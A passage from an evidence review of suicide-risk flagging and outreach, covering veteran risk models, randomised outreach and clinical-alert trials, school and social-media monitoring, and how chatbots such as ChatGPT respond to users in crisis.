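
None of these differences is statistically significant, so they don't show that the programme increased suicides. But the 12-month result makes a large benefit over the first year look unlikely, if the comparison groups are sound. Dent and colleagues caution that they may not have fully accounted for differences between the groups' risks over time. They also found no effect on deaths from all external causes, such as accidents, or on deaths overall.

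Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over 12 months. In 2017 and 2018, the two risk groups together gained about 49,000 veterans a year. At that rate, collecting enough data to find out whether the programme saves lives would take nearly 30 years, which is impractical.

Even if REACH VET reduces suicide attempts, it may not reduce deaths. Dent and colleagues suggest that it may work less well for the veterans most likely to die. People who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health than people who survive an attempt. A simpler possibility is that it does prevent some deaths, but too few for these studies to detect.

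Neither evaluation supports David Shulkin's statement to Government Executive that research had shown the programme was saving lives. Shulkin led VA's health service and then the whole department when the programme began.

The programme could not have had much effect on the total number of suicides in any case. In 2018, 98% of suicides in the month after the model ran were among patients it had not flagged (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025, *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*). Preventing every suicide among flagged veterans would have reduced that month's total by only 2%. According to GAO, VA acknowledges in its national strategy that such targeted outreach cannot significantly reduce the overall veteran suicide rate.

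### The revised model

VA switched to a new version of the model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025, according to McCarthy. It adds risk factors such as military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Government Executive reports that the revision followed an investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, which found that the old model gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women.

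Dent and colleagues used data that end in 2021, so their results apply only to the old model. The new model may find people the old one missed, but whether it prevents more harm also depends on what clinicians do for them. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped develop the original model, proposed applying a different model to veterans who had recently been in hospital. He told Government Executive that this would find three times as many of those who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

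### A randomised trial of outreach

The strongest evidence about harm comes from a trial that didn't use a risk model. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, tested two inexpensive programmes in four US health systems. Patients there routinely fill in a depression questionnaire, and software flagged those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the past 14 days. Between 2015 and 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 18,882 of these patients to one of three groups:

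- **Usual care.** These patients continued with their normal treatment, and the researchers never contacted them.
- **Care management.** A care manager regularly sent messages to assess the patient's risk, encouraged suitable follow-up care and passed recommendations to the patient's clinicians.
- **Skills training.** Online videos taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), such as mindfulness and slow breathing, and a coach sent messages encouraging practice. Full DBT is a much more intensive treatment with individual and group sessions.

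Both programmes lasted up to a year and ran mainly through the messaging system that patients already used to contact their clinicians. Patients who didn't respond to an invitation got a reminder after three days and further invitations four and eight weeks later (Simon and Shortreed, 2021, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*).

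The researchers assigned patients before contacting any of them and analysed them by intention to treat, so the trial tested the effect of offering a programme to everyone a health system flags, including people who ignore the offer. Most earlier trials of suicide prevention treatments had recruited a few hundred volunteers, so they tested whether a treatment helps people who want it.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
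|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Took part at all | | 31% | 39% |
| Still taking part after nine months | | 17% | 2% |
| Patients who harmed themselves within 18 months | 162 (3.1%) | 172 (3.3%) | 206 (3.9%) |
| Risk compared with usual care | | 7% higher | 29% higher |
| 97.5% confidence interval | | 16% lower to 37% higher | 2% to 64% higher |

The self-harm percentages are higher than the counts alone would give, apparently because they allow for patients who left the health systems before 18 months. The counts include 45 deaths across the three groups, too few to compare the groups on deaths alone.

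Care management did not significantly change how many patients harmed themselves, and the trial was large enough that a reduction of more than 16% is unlikely. Significantly more patients harmed themselves in the group offered skills training than in usual care, about eight more per thousand.

These results don't show that flagging people is useless, because the same programmes might have had a different effect on patients with no other care. Usual care already included routine questionnaires, risk assessments and safety plans for patients at high risk, according to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*. Everyone in the trial also had access to specialist mental health services, according to *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC).

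### Why skills training might have caused harm

Chance could explain this result, since the confidence interval barely excludes no effect. When the researchers counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, the risk was 34% higher with skills training, but there were fewer cases and the difference was not statistically significant. With a broader definition that included some injuries not originally recorded as self-harm, the risk was 17% higher, which was also not significant.

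Another possibility is that the programme made self-harm more visible. Patients in touch with a coach might be more willing to seek treatment after harming themselves, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate. The researchers counted severe cases separately partly to check this, because people have less choice about seeking care for a serious injury. The increase was at least as large for severe cases, which counts against this explanation. The increase was smaller under the broader definition, as expected if the programme mainly affected how doctors recorded injuries, but adding injuries that were not self-harm would also make the increase smaller.

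Simon and colleagues suggest that some patients were dissatisfied with the limited help and became more discouraged. In both programmes, patients who started but stopped within three months had the highest risk, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). Patients who declined the offer had the lowest risk. About 26% of patients offered skills training started and then stopped within three months, compared with 5% of those offered care management. This difference could explain why only skills training seemed to increase self-harm.

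However, the patients who dropped out may already have been doing worse than the others. If discouragement among them explained the whole increase, skills training would have had to raise their risk by about three percentage points. That would be a large effect for a few videos and messages, since the average patient's entire risk under usual care was about three percent.

Programme design may also have been at fault. The Mental Elf criticises the use of four isolated DBT skills without face-to-face contact. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University argued that the problem may have been how the trial delivered the treatments, not the treatments themselves. Simon told the NIH Collaboratory that the programmes lacked real-time feedback about how patients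 were reacting to the messages, and that a team should stop contacting a patient who finds the messages unhelpful.

All of these explanations are uncertain, but the trial suggests that even a supportive message with some self-help material, which a service might reasonably assume is harmless, can do more harm than good. In that case, the benefit *b* in the break-even rule is negative.

Late in the trial, the data also crossed the threshold for a safety warning, but this was a false alarm caused by leaving some patients out of the comparison. For safety checks during the trial, an ethics board had barred the team from using outcome data from patients who refused a programme. About 20% to 25% of patients in the two programme groups refused, and they turned out to have the lowest risk, so excluding them made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. When the team added them back in,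 the warning disappeared and the safety board let the trial continue.

### Getting doctors to act on an alert

A flag in a medical record helps only if the doctor notices it and has time to respond. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of showing a flag to clinicians at three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, increase the risk of suicide, but the clinics did not routinely ask every patient about it.

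When a patient checked in, a model used their medical record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. It flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) where the estimate was at least 2%. The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit to trigger either a pop-up that interrupted the clinician's work or a notice of the high risk score in a side panel of the patient's record.

| | Pop-up | Side panel |
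|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The main outcome was whether clinicians indicated in the alert that they would assess the patient. They did so for 42% of the pop-ups, though VUMC News' *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes these as assessments carried out. Clinicians' notes recorded an assessment in only about half of these cases. Some clinicians may have assessed a patient without writing it down, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 42%. Even 22% is well above the side panel's 4%.

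Clinicians also recorded assessments more often with the pop-up than with no alert. In the same months a year earlier, when there was no alert, they had recorded one at 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The rate with the side panel was lower than 8%, perhaps because clinicians who sometimes saw pop-ups took the absence of one as a sign that nothing was wrong. The comparison with the earlier year was not randomized, so the two periods may also have differed in other ways.

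The trial was too small to measure an effect on suicide attempts. Neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts, attempts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits within 30 days. But the model had estimated these 561 patients' average risk of attempting suicide at more than 3%, so about 19 of them would have attempted suicide if its estimates had been right. The records may have missed some attempts, particularly if patients went to another hospital, but probably not all of them. The model therefore seems to have greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, and most of the assessments it prompted may have been for people in no immediate danger.

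### Alert fatigue

Pop-ups add to *alert fatigue*, the tendency of clinicians who see many alerts to start dismissing them without reading them. A short trial can easily miss this effect. Medical software already interrupts doctors about things like drug interactions and overdue tests, so a new pop-up about suicide has to compete with those alerts and may make clinicians less attentive to them.

In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a study of alerts about heart failure treatment, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) note that noninterruptive alerts may cause less fatigue. Walsh and colleagues add that clinicians tend to prefer these alerts but may not notice them. The Vanderbilt results show how much a service could lose by choosing noninterruptive alerts because clinicians prefer them.

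The trial provides little evidence about how long the pop-up's advantage would last. The 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each. Even with so few alerts, they chose not to assess the patient in 58% of cases. If a hospital used the same alert in every department, with a threshold that flagged 8% of visits, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would be interrupted about eight times a week. After a year at that rate, clinicians could become much less responsive, especially if most assessments found nothing.

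### What links a flag to less harm

Each of these studies covers a different part of the chain from a flag to less harm.

| | REACH VET evaluations | Outreach trial | Vanderbilt trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raised the flag | Risk model | Answer to a questionnaire | Risk model |
| Random assignment | No | Yes | Yes, between two alerts |
| What followed the flag | Clinicians reached 61% of flagged veterans in December 2018 | 31% and 39% took part in the programmes | Notes recorded an assessment at 22% and 4% of visits |
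| Effect on harm | Fewer recorded attempts, no detected effect on deaths | No benefit from care management, more self-harm with skills training | Too small to tell |

The outreach trial provides the best evidence on harm, but its results may not apply to people flagged by a model. Its patients had told their health service about their suicidal thoughts, so a message about those thoughts would not have been a complete surprise. A model can flag someone who has never mentioned suicide to a doctor. That person might find the contact more intrusive, or might benefit more because nobody had offered help before. In a preliminary analysis, Simon and Shortreed found no clear sign that either programme's effect depended on the risk a model had predicted for the patient, but the trial had too few cases of self-harm to rule out such a difference.

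The REACH VET evaluations and the Vanderbilt trial used models, but none of them both randomly assigned flagged patients to receive help or not and had enough cases to compare the groups' rates of self-harm. In January 2025, Walsh and colleagues wrote that they knew of no randomised trial of a system like REACH VET, and called for a larger trial comparing alerts with ordinary care. The trial planned by Stumbo and colleagues would come closer, because it would introduce a risk model in a random order and then count suicide attempts.

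## Crisis prompts and emergency calls on online platforms and in schools

Support apps, social networks and schools use software that scans what people write for signs of a crisis. Some respond with a helpline number, while others contact the person's school or the police. In a randomised trial on the support app Koko, a short exercise made flagged users more likely to say they had used a crisis service, but the trial did not measure self-harm. Facebook and the companies that monitor pupils mostly publish counts of alerts, which don't show whether the interventions reduced harm.

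### The Koko experiment

On the Koko app, people post anonymously about stressful situations and other users help them see the problem differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested two ways of responding when the app's software flags a post. Morris co-founded Koko, a for-profit company.

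Koko randomly assigned the 39,450 people who signed up between 10 August and 20 September 2017 to one of two versions of the app. The versions differed only for users whom the software later flagged. Of the 29,304 people who posted, the software flagged 1,580 (5.4%) as possibly at risk of serious and imminent physical harm, from themselves or from someone else. If the software was less than 95% confident about a post, three trained moderators judged it, taking 77 seconds on average.

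Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services, much like the referrals that chatbots show, and the control group saw nothing more. The app also asked the intervention group how likely they were to use the services, and about 22% said "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not getting in touch and could tap one to read a short reply. For example, users who feared that a helpline would send the police could read that this happens in less than 1% of cases. The most common reasons were just wanting to chat (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%).

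Five hours later, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services.

| | List and exercise | List only |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up | 325 (42%) | 327 (41%) |
| Reported using a crisis service, among those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Reported using a crisis service, among everyone flagged | 20.5% | 16.1% |

Among users who answered, those offered the exercise were 23% more likely to report using a service (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). The last row is the intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service. On that assumption, the exercise led one more person to use a service for every 23 flagged. The paper gives the relative increase for this row as 20%, but its percentages imply 27%.

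The low response rate makes the result less certain. Similar shares of the two groups answered, but the exercise may have affected which users answered. It may also have made users more willing to say they had used a service, because the bot asking them had just encouraged them to use one.

It is also unclear what users meant by trying a service. Among those who had told the app they weren't in crisis, 41% later reported using one, as did 48% of those who said they had been writing about someone else. Both rates were about the same as everyone else's. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these users had been in crisis after all. Some people may also have counted tapping on a link as using a service. The paper lists the service as unknown for more than 40% of those who reported using one.

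The trial does not show whether the exercise reduced self-harm. Its only follow-up came a median of 11 hours after users saw the list, and the paper reports no self-harm outcome. Because Koko does not record users' identities, the researchers could not have looked up their hospital or death records. The trial also does not test whether flagging people and showing them a helpline number helps, because this was done for both groups.

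The trial also shows how the share of flags that are correct depends on how common crises are. On a test set of posts labelled by trained coders, the software had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%, and 90% of the posts it flagged were crises. These figures imply that about a fifth of the test posts were crises. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a system that flags only 5.4% of users would be correct for roughly two thirds of them. In the trial, 66% of flagged users agreed that they were in crisis.

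*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a Dutch randomised trial of a similar exercise for people with severe suicidal thoughts. This exercise also aims to increase contact with a helpline, so a good result would not show how much that contact helps.

The United States introduced 988, its national helpline number, in July 2022. Over the next two and a half years, the suicide rate among young people was 11% lower than expected from earlier trends, according to a study in the medical journal JAMA reported by the Miami Herald. The difference was largest in states where the helpline answered more calls. But Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that those states may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally, which makes the helpline's effect hard to isolate.

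### Facebook's calls to emergency services

In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), Facebook announced that it was using software to find posts and live videos in which someone might be expressing suicidal thoughts. A trained reviewer looks at what the software flags. If the reviewer thinks the person is at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may ask local emergency services to make a *welfare check*, a visit to see whether the person is safe. Facebook did not introduce the system in the European Union, where data protection law restricts the collection of health details.

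Facebook reported more than 100 welfare checks in the first month. By September 2018, Facebook (2018) put the total at more than 1,000. Two months later, its head of safety cited 3,500 reports in the past year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). These figures exclude checks prompted by another user's report.

Either the system grew very quickly in those two months or the company had changed what it was counting. A report to emergency services does not always lead to a completed visit. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the same number for a third measure, saying that Facebook had helped responders reach around 3,500 people "who needed help" (Advisory Board, 2019). That would be true only if responders had found every person and the reviewers had made no mistakes.

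Facebook does not appear to have published any data on outcomes. The figures above don't show how many people were in danger when help arrived, how many went to hospital or how many were alive a month later. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* notes that there is little public information even about what a welfare check involves, including whether Facebook passes on the person's location.

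Meta's *Suicide prevention* page states that these checks "have saved lives". This is plausible, because a system that calls for help ten times a day will sometimes reach a person in crisis. But the statement does not show how many lives were saved or how many people were visited unnecessarily. Advisory Board also describes a New York Times review of four police reports, which suggested that the programme does not always work as intended, though four cases are too few to estimate how often it fails.

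### Software that monitors pupils

Thousands of US school districts use software that reads what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes Gaggle, one of the largest systems. About 1,500 districts use it to monitor some 6 million pupils. An algorithm scans pupils' searches and writing day and night and sends screenshots of anything worrying to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it might be serious. If the danger seems imminent, the reviewers phone school officials, and if nobody answers, they may ask the police for a welfare check.

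The next table combines figures from that investigation with figures from the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025).

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | Further details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 pupils flagged | About 10% of all pupils |
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues |
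| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

These counts are hard to compare. Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so its total comes to about one alert per 800 pupils a year, while Vancouver's alerts concerned one pupil in ten. Differences in how troubled the pupils are seem unlikely to explain an 80-fold gap. Polk's figure covers the alerts that the district's safety programme received, which may be only the most serious ones.

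Of the four, only Lawrence has a figure for false alarms. Just over a third of its alerts were correct, even though Gaggle has people check what the algorithm finds. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The software also flagged a girl who was editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health", and pupils in a photography class had to go to the principal's office because it had wrongly flagged their pictures as nudity. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. Lurye writes that companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, so the public learns them only when a school keeps its own records.

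Responding to alerts takes time that counsellors could spend with pupils who ask for help. Reason (2024), summarising New York Times reporting, says that the head of counselling in a Missouri district spent about a quarter of his working hours on alerts, and other counsellors about a third. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor according to Bryan and Lurye. A district deciding whether to buy the software should therefore ask whether it would prevent more harm than another counsellor would.

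An alert can also expose a pupil's secrets. School officials in Vancouver learned from screenshots that at least six pupils might be gay or transgender, or were struggling with their gender. The district then accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted documents. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023.

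### When the police respond

The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts often rely on local police to check on pupils when alerts arrive after hours. Some staff also call the police because they fear blame. In a case described by Reason, a counsellor told a girl's mother that she had felt she had to call the police, because she could not have forgiven herself if the girl had been hurt.

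In Polk County, about one alert in seven led to involuntary hospitalisation under the Baker Act, a Florida law that allows authorities to require a mental health evaluation for someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Officials evidently thought these pupils were in danger, but the figures don't show whether they were right or whether the pupils were safer afterwards. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and unhelpful, but he gave no figures.

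Facebook's and Polk County's counts don't cover injuries during visits or whether people were less willing to seek help afterwards. Koko provides indirect evidence on the second point, since more than two in five reluctant users did not want the police called. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite a study in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines gave fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to getting help. If frequent police visits add to these fears, they could deter people whom the software never flags from seeking help. The break-even rule given earlier omits this possible harm because it counts only the effects on people who are flagged.

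Even without that drawback, the accuracy in Lawrence would barely justify sending the police after every alert. Under the invented figures used earlier, police visits do more good than harm only if more than 33% of alerts are right. Lawrence's accuracy was just above this, but many of its genuine alerts were probably about problems that a counsellor could handle.

The same software also looks for threats against other people, and false alarms about these can be much more harmful. In August 2023, Gaggle flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had made in a chat with classmates. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in jail overnight. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the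 software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, writes that schools now monitor even email drafts that students write off campus and use them as grounds for punishment.

### Rescues

Many schools believe monitoring has saved lives. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A former superintendent near Seattle told Bryan and Lurye about a pupil, possibly a trafficking victim, who knew a staff member was reading what they typed and used the software to ask for help.

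An account like this can be good evidence that the software helped one person, particularly if nobody else knew of the danger. It can't show how often that happens, or how many others the alerts harmed. Single failures are equally limited evidence. In 2024, a teenager in Owasso, where the school district was using Gaggle, died by suicide after relentless bullying, but that doesn't show that the software never helps.

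Companies sometimes assume that every alert prevented harm. GoGuardian (2025), which sells a suicide-alert tool called Beacon, states that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to its footnote, this is the number of at-risk students Beacon alerted schools about. The claim is true only if every alert was correct, every student would otherwise have come to harm, and every school prevented it.

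GoGuardian also points to a district in Neosho, Missouri, which reported no suicides in the four years after it adopted Beacon, after previously having a rate 30 times the national average. The district introduced other support for pupils alongside the software, and an extreme rate in a small population is likely to fall anyway. A district with 5,000 pupils and a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year would go four years without a suicide about one time in seven by chance.

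### Comparisons with a control group

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024, first published in 2023) is a preliminary study by the research organisation RAND of how schools use monitoring software and what people think of it, so it could not measure the effect on suicides. According to Bryan and Lurye, it found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. EFF, a digital rights group critical of monitoring, nevertheless concludes from it that monitoring may do more harm than good, while K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that RAND considers monitoring a potentially useful way to prevent suicide. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counsellors.

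*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares youth suicide rates in 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 control counties. The rates were similar in the two groups before the COVID-19 pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjustment for population and region. GoGuardian's blog post about the study (2025) uses the words "We analyzed", which suggests that the company did the research itself.

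Counties did not adopt Beacon at random. Those that did may also have hired counsellors or started other programmes, and the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. Limiting the comparison to "sustained" use could also add bias if it excluded counties that gave up on the software, because the result would then be closer to a per-protocol analysis than to a test of adopting Beacon. The researchers describe causal inferences as limited.

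The size of the difference is another reason for doubt. Beacon can prevent a suicide only if the young person attends a school that uses it, the software flags them, and the school's response saves them. Suppose that, among young people who would otherwise die by suicide, 70% attend such a school, Beacon flags half of those, and the school saves half of those flagged. Even under these generous assumptions, youth suicides in the county would fall by only 17.5%. Some of the 26.4% difference probably has another cause, and the study can't show whether Beacon caused any of it.

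*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) compared 227 young people who had a severe suicide or self-harm alert with 1,135 similar ones who did not. The alerts were associated with online risk factors such as cyberbullying, a finding that could help developers improve their detectors. But the comparison cannot show whether monitoring reduced self-harm, because schools were monitoring both groups and the outcome was itself an alert.

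## How chatbots respond to users in crisis

Widely used chatbots almost always give a crisis referral when someone writes about suicide. An audit published in October 2026 found that all 17 chatbots it tested gave one, but eight usually stopped recommending outside help as soon as the user declined it. Companies grade the quality of the replies, which doesn't show what users do next. Two surveys asked users what they did, but neither had a control group, so they can't show whether a referral makes anyone safer.

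### From message to referral

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT to notice signs of distress and respond with a crisis referral. It also passes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, so the reply may not come from the model the user chose. The helpline panel may also appear, and automated monitoring sometimes sends the conversation to human reviewers.

A single message is often not enough to judge risk, because a question that looks harmless can signal danger if the user was talking about suicide an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes in which a specially trained model records earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

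The notes could help ChatGPT recognise people who reveal their intentions gradually. But a wrong note can influence later conversations as well as the current one. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors.

### Trusted Contact

Most referrals rely on the user to contact someone. But ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI began introducing in May 2026, can alert someone the user has chosen. The contact must be an adult, and the feature stays off unless they accept the invitation within a week. Either person can end the arrangement later.

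If the monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation, so the user has a chance to get in touch first. Trained reviewers then read the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets an email, text or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on doing so.

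Leaving the chat out of the alert protects the user's privacy and probably makes people more willing to sign up, but it also makes it hard for the contact to judge urgency. For the alert to help, the contact still has to see it, reach the user and respond well. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., when many contacts will be asleep.

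The feature can only help people who have set it up. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR in 2026 that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's reporter, who used ChatGPT, had never been told about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When the reporter asked about it in voice mode, where the feature doesn't work, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. These cases show that OpenAI doesn't tell every user about the feature, but they are too few to show how many users it does tell.

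According to the spokesperson, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone is typing about suicidal thoughts and seems very distressed. That is late, since the contact may take days to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people with experience of suicidal thoughts also wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Deposit limits on gambling sites similarly rely on people deciding in a "cold" state.

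People who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be the least likely to sign up. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died before the feature existed, and it might not have helped her, because she would have had to name someone and explain why.

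Making the feature optional keeps human review manageable. Checking every flag from the hypothetical detector described earlier would take about 19,000 reviewers. If 2% of users had named a contact and staff reviewed only those users' flags, fewer than 400 would be enough. But OpenAI would have nobody to alert for the other 98% of people at risk.

Even a small share of ChatGPT's users can create a lot of work for reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. This may not be the team that handles Trusted Contact, but it shows why a one-hour target doesn't guarantee a response within an hour.

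### Alerts to parents

OpenAI can also alert parents with linked accounts if their teenager shows signs of acute distress. Adult users choose a contact they trust, but a teenager's alert goes to the linked parent. That could make things worse if the parent is contributing to the distress. In one case, a school's monitoring software outed a pupil to an unsupportive family.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* gives more detail on the Common Sense Media tests mentioned earlier. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. If OpenAI sent alerts in 20% of such cases and each account were an independent test, the chance of seeing no alerts across 13 accounts would be about 1 in 18.

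The accounts may not have been independent, because a single fault, such as a problem with linking new accounts, could have blocked every alert. If the results, which OpenAI disputes, are typical, the feature could do harm, because a parent who expects an alert may assume that no alert means all is well and ask fewer questions.

### What companies measure

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had cut the share of ChatGPT's replies that fell short of the company's standards from 23% to 9% in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Software graded the replies against a guide that OpenAI had written with the help of clinicians. The drop is a reduction of about 61%, and OpenAI estimated a similar reduction, 65%, in real conversations.

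The size of the improvement depends on the test. On another of OpenAI's tests, which covers stated intent to self-harm, the same two versions of the model scored 87% and 93%, so unsatisfactory replies fell by about half. OpenAI chose the prompts in both tests because they are hard, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT responds well to ordinary users.

The standard is also open to dispute, because clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means that 91% of replies followed OpenAI's guide, which another group of clinicians might have written differently.

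In May 2026, OpenAI said that updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting point. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many unsafe replies. OpenAI's August 2026 figures are clearer. On its standard self-harm test, GPT-5.5 Instant went from 84% to 94% over two updates, and two newer models scored 93%. OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier reports, so they don't show whether ChatGPT has improved on the 91% from 2025.

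Better replies matter because a bad reply can itself cause harm. But these scores rate only the reply, so ChatGPT could score 100% even if no user ever called a helpline, told a friend or felt any safer.

### After the user declines help

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user turns down a referral. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Every conversation opened with one of 15 statements written by clinicians. Five expressed a wish to be dead, five thoughts of suicide, and five an intention to act.

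Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. This continued until the chatbot replied without a referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten messages about medieval history. A language model checked each reply for a referral, meaning any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the conversation.

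The chatbots' first replies had nearly the same content. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of conversations it came in the first reply. Almost all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. In about 73% of first replies, the chatbot also asked whether the user was safe.

The chatbots differed greatly in how persistently they recommended outside help after the user refused it. Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The next table shows seven of the 17 chatbots.

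| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral even after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | Replies after the change of subject that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99% | 2% | 99% | 1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 91% | 11% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 66% | 97% | 89% | 91% |
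| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 21% | 99% | 55% | 54% |
| ChatGPT default model (OpenAI) | 0% | 98% | 34% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0% | 84% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 100% | 76% | 23% |

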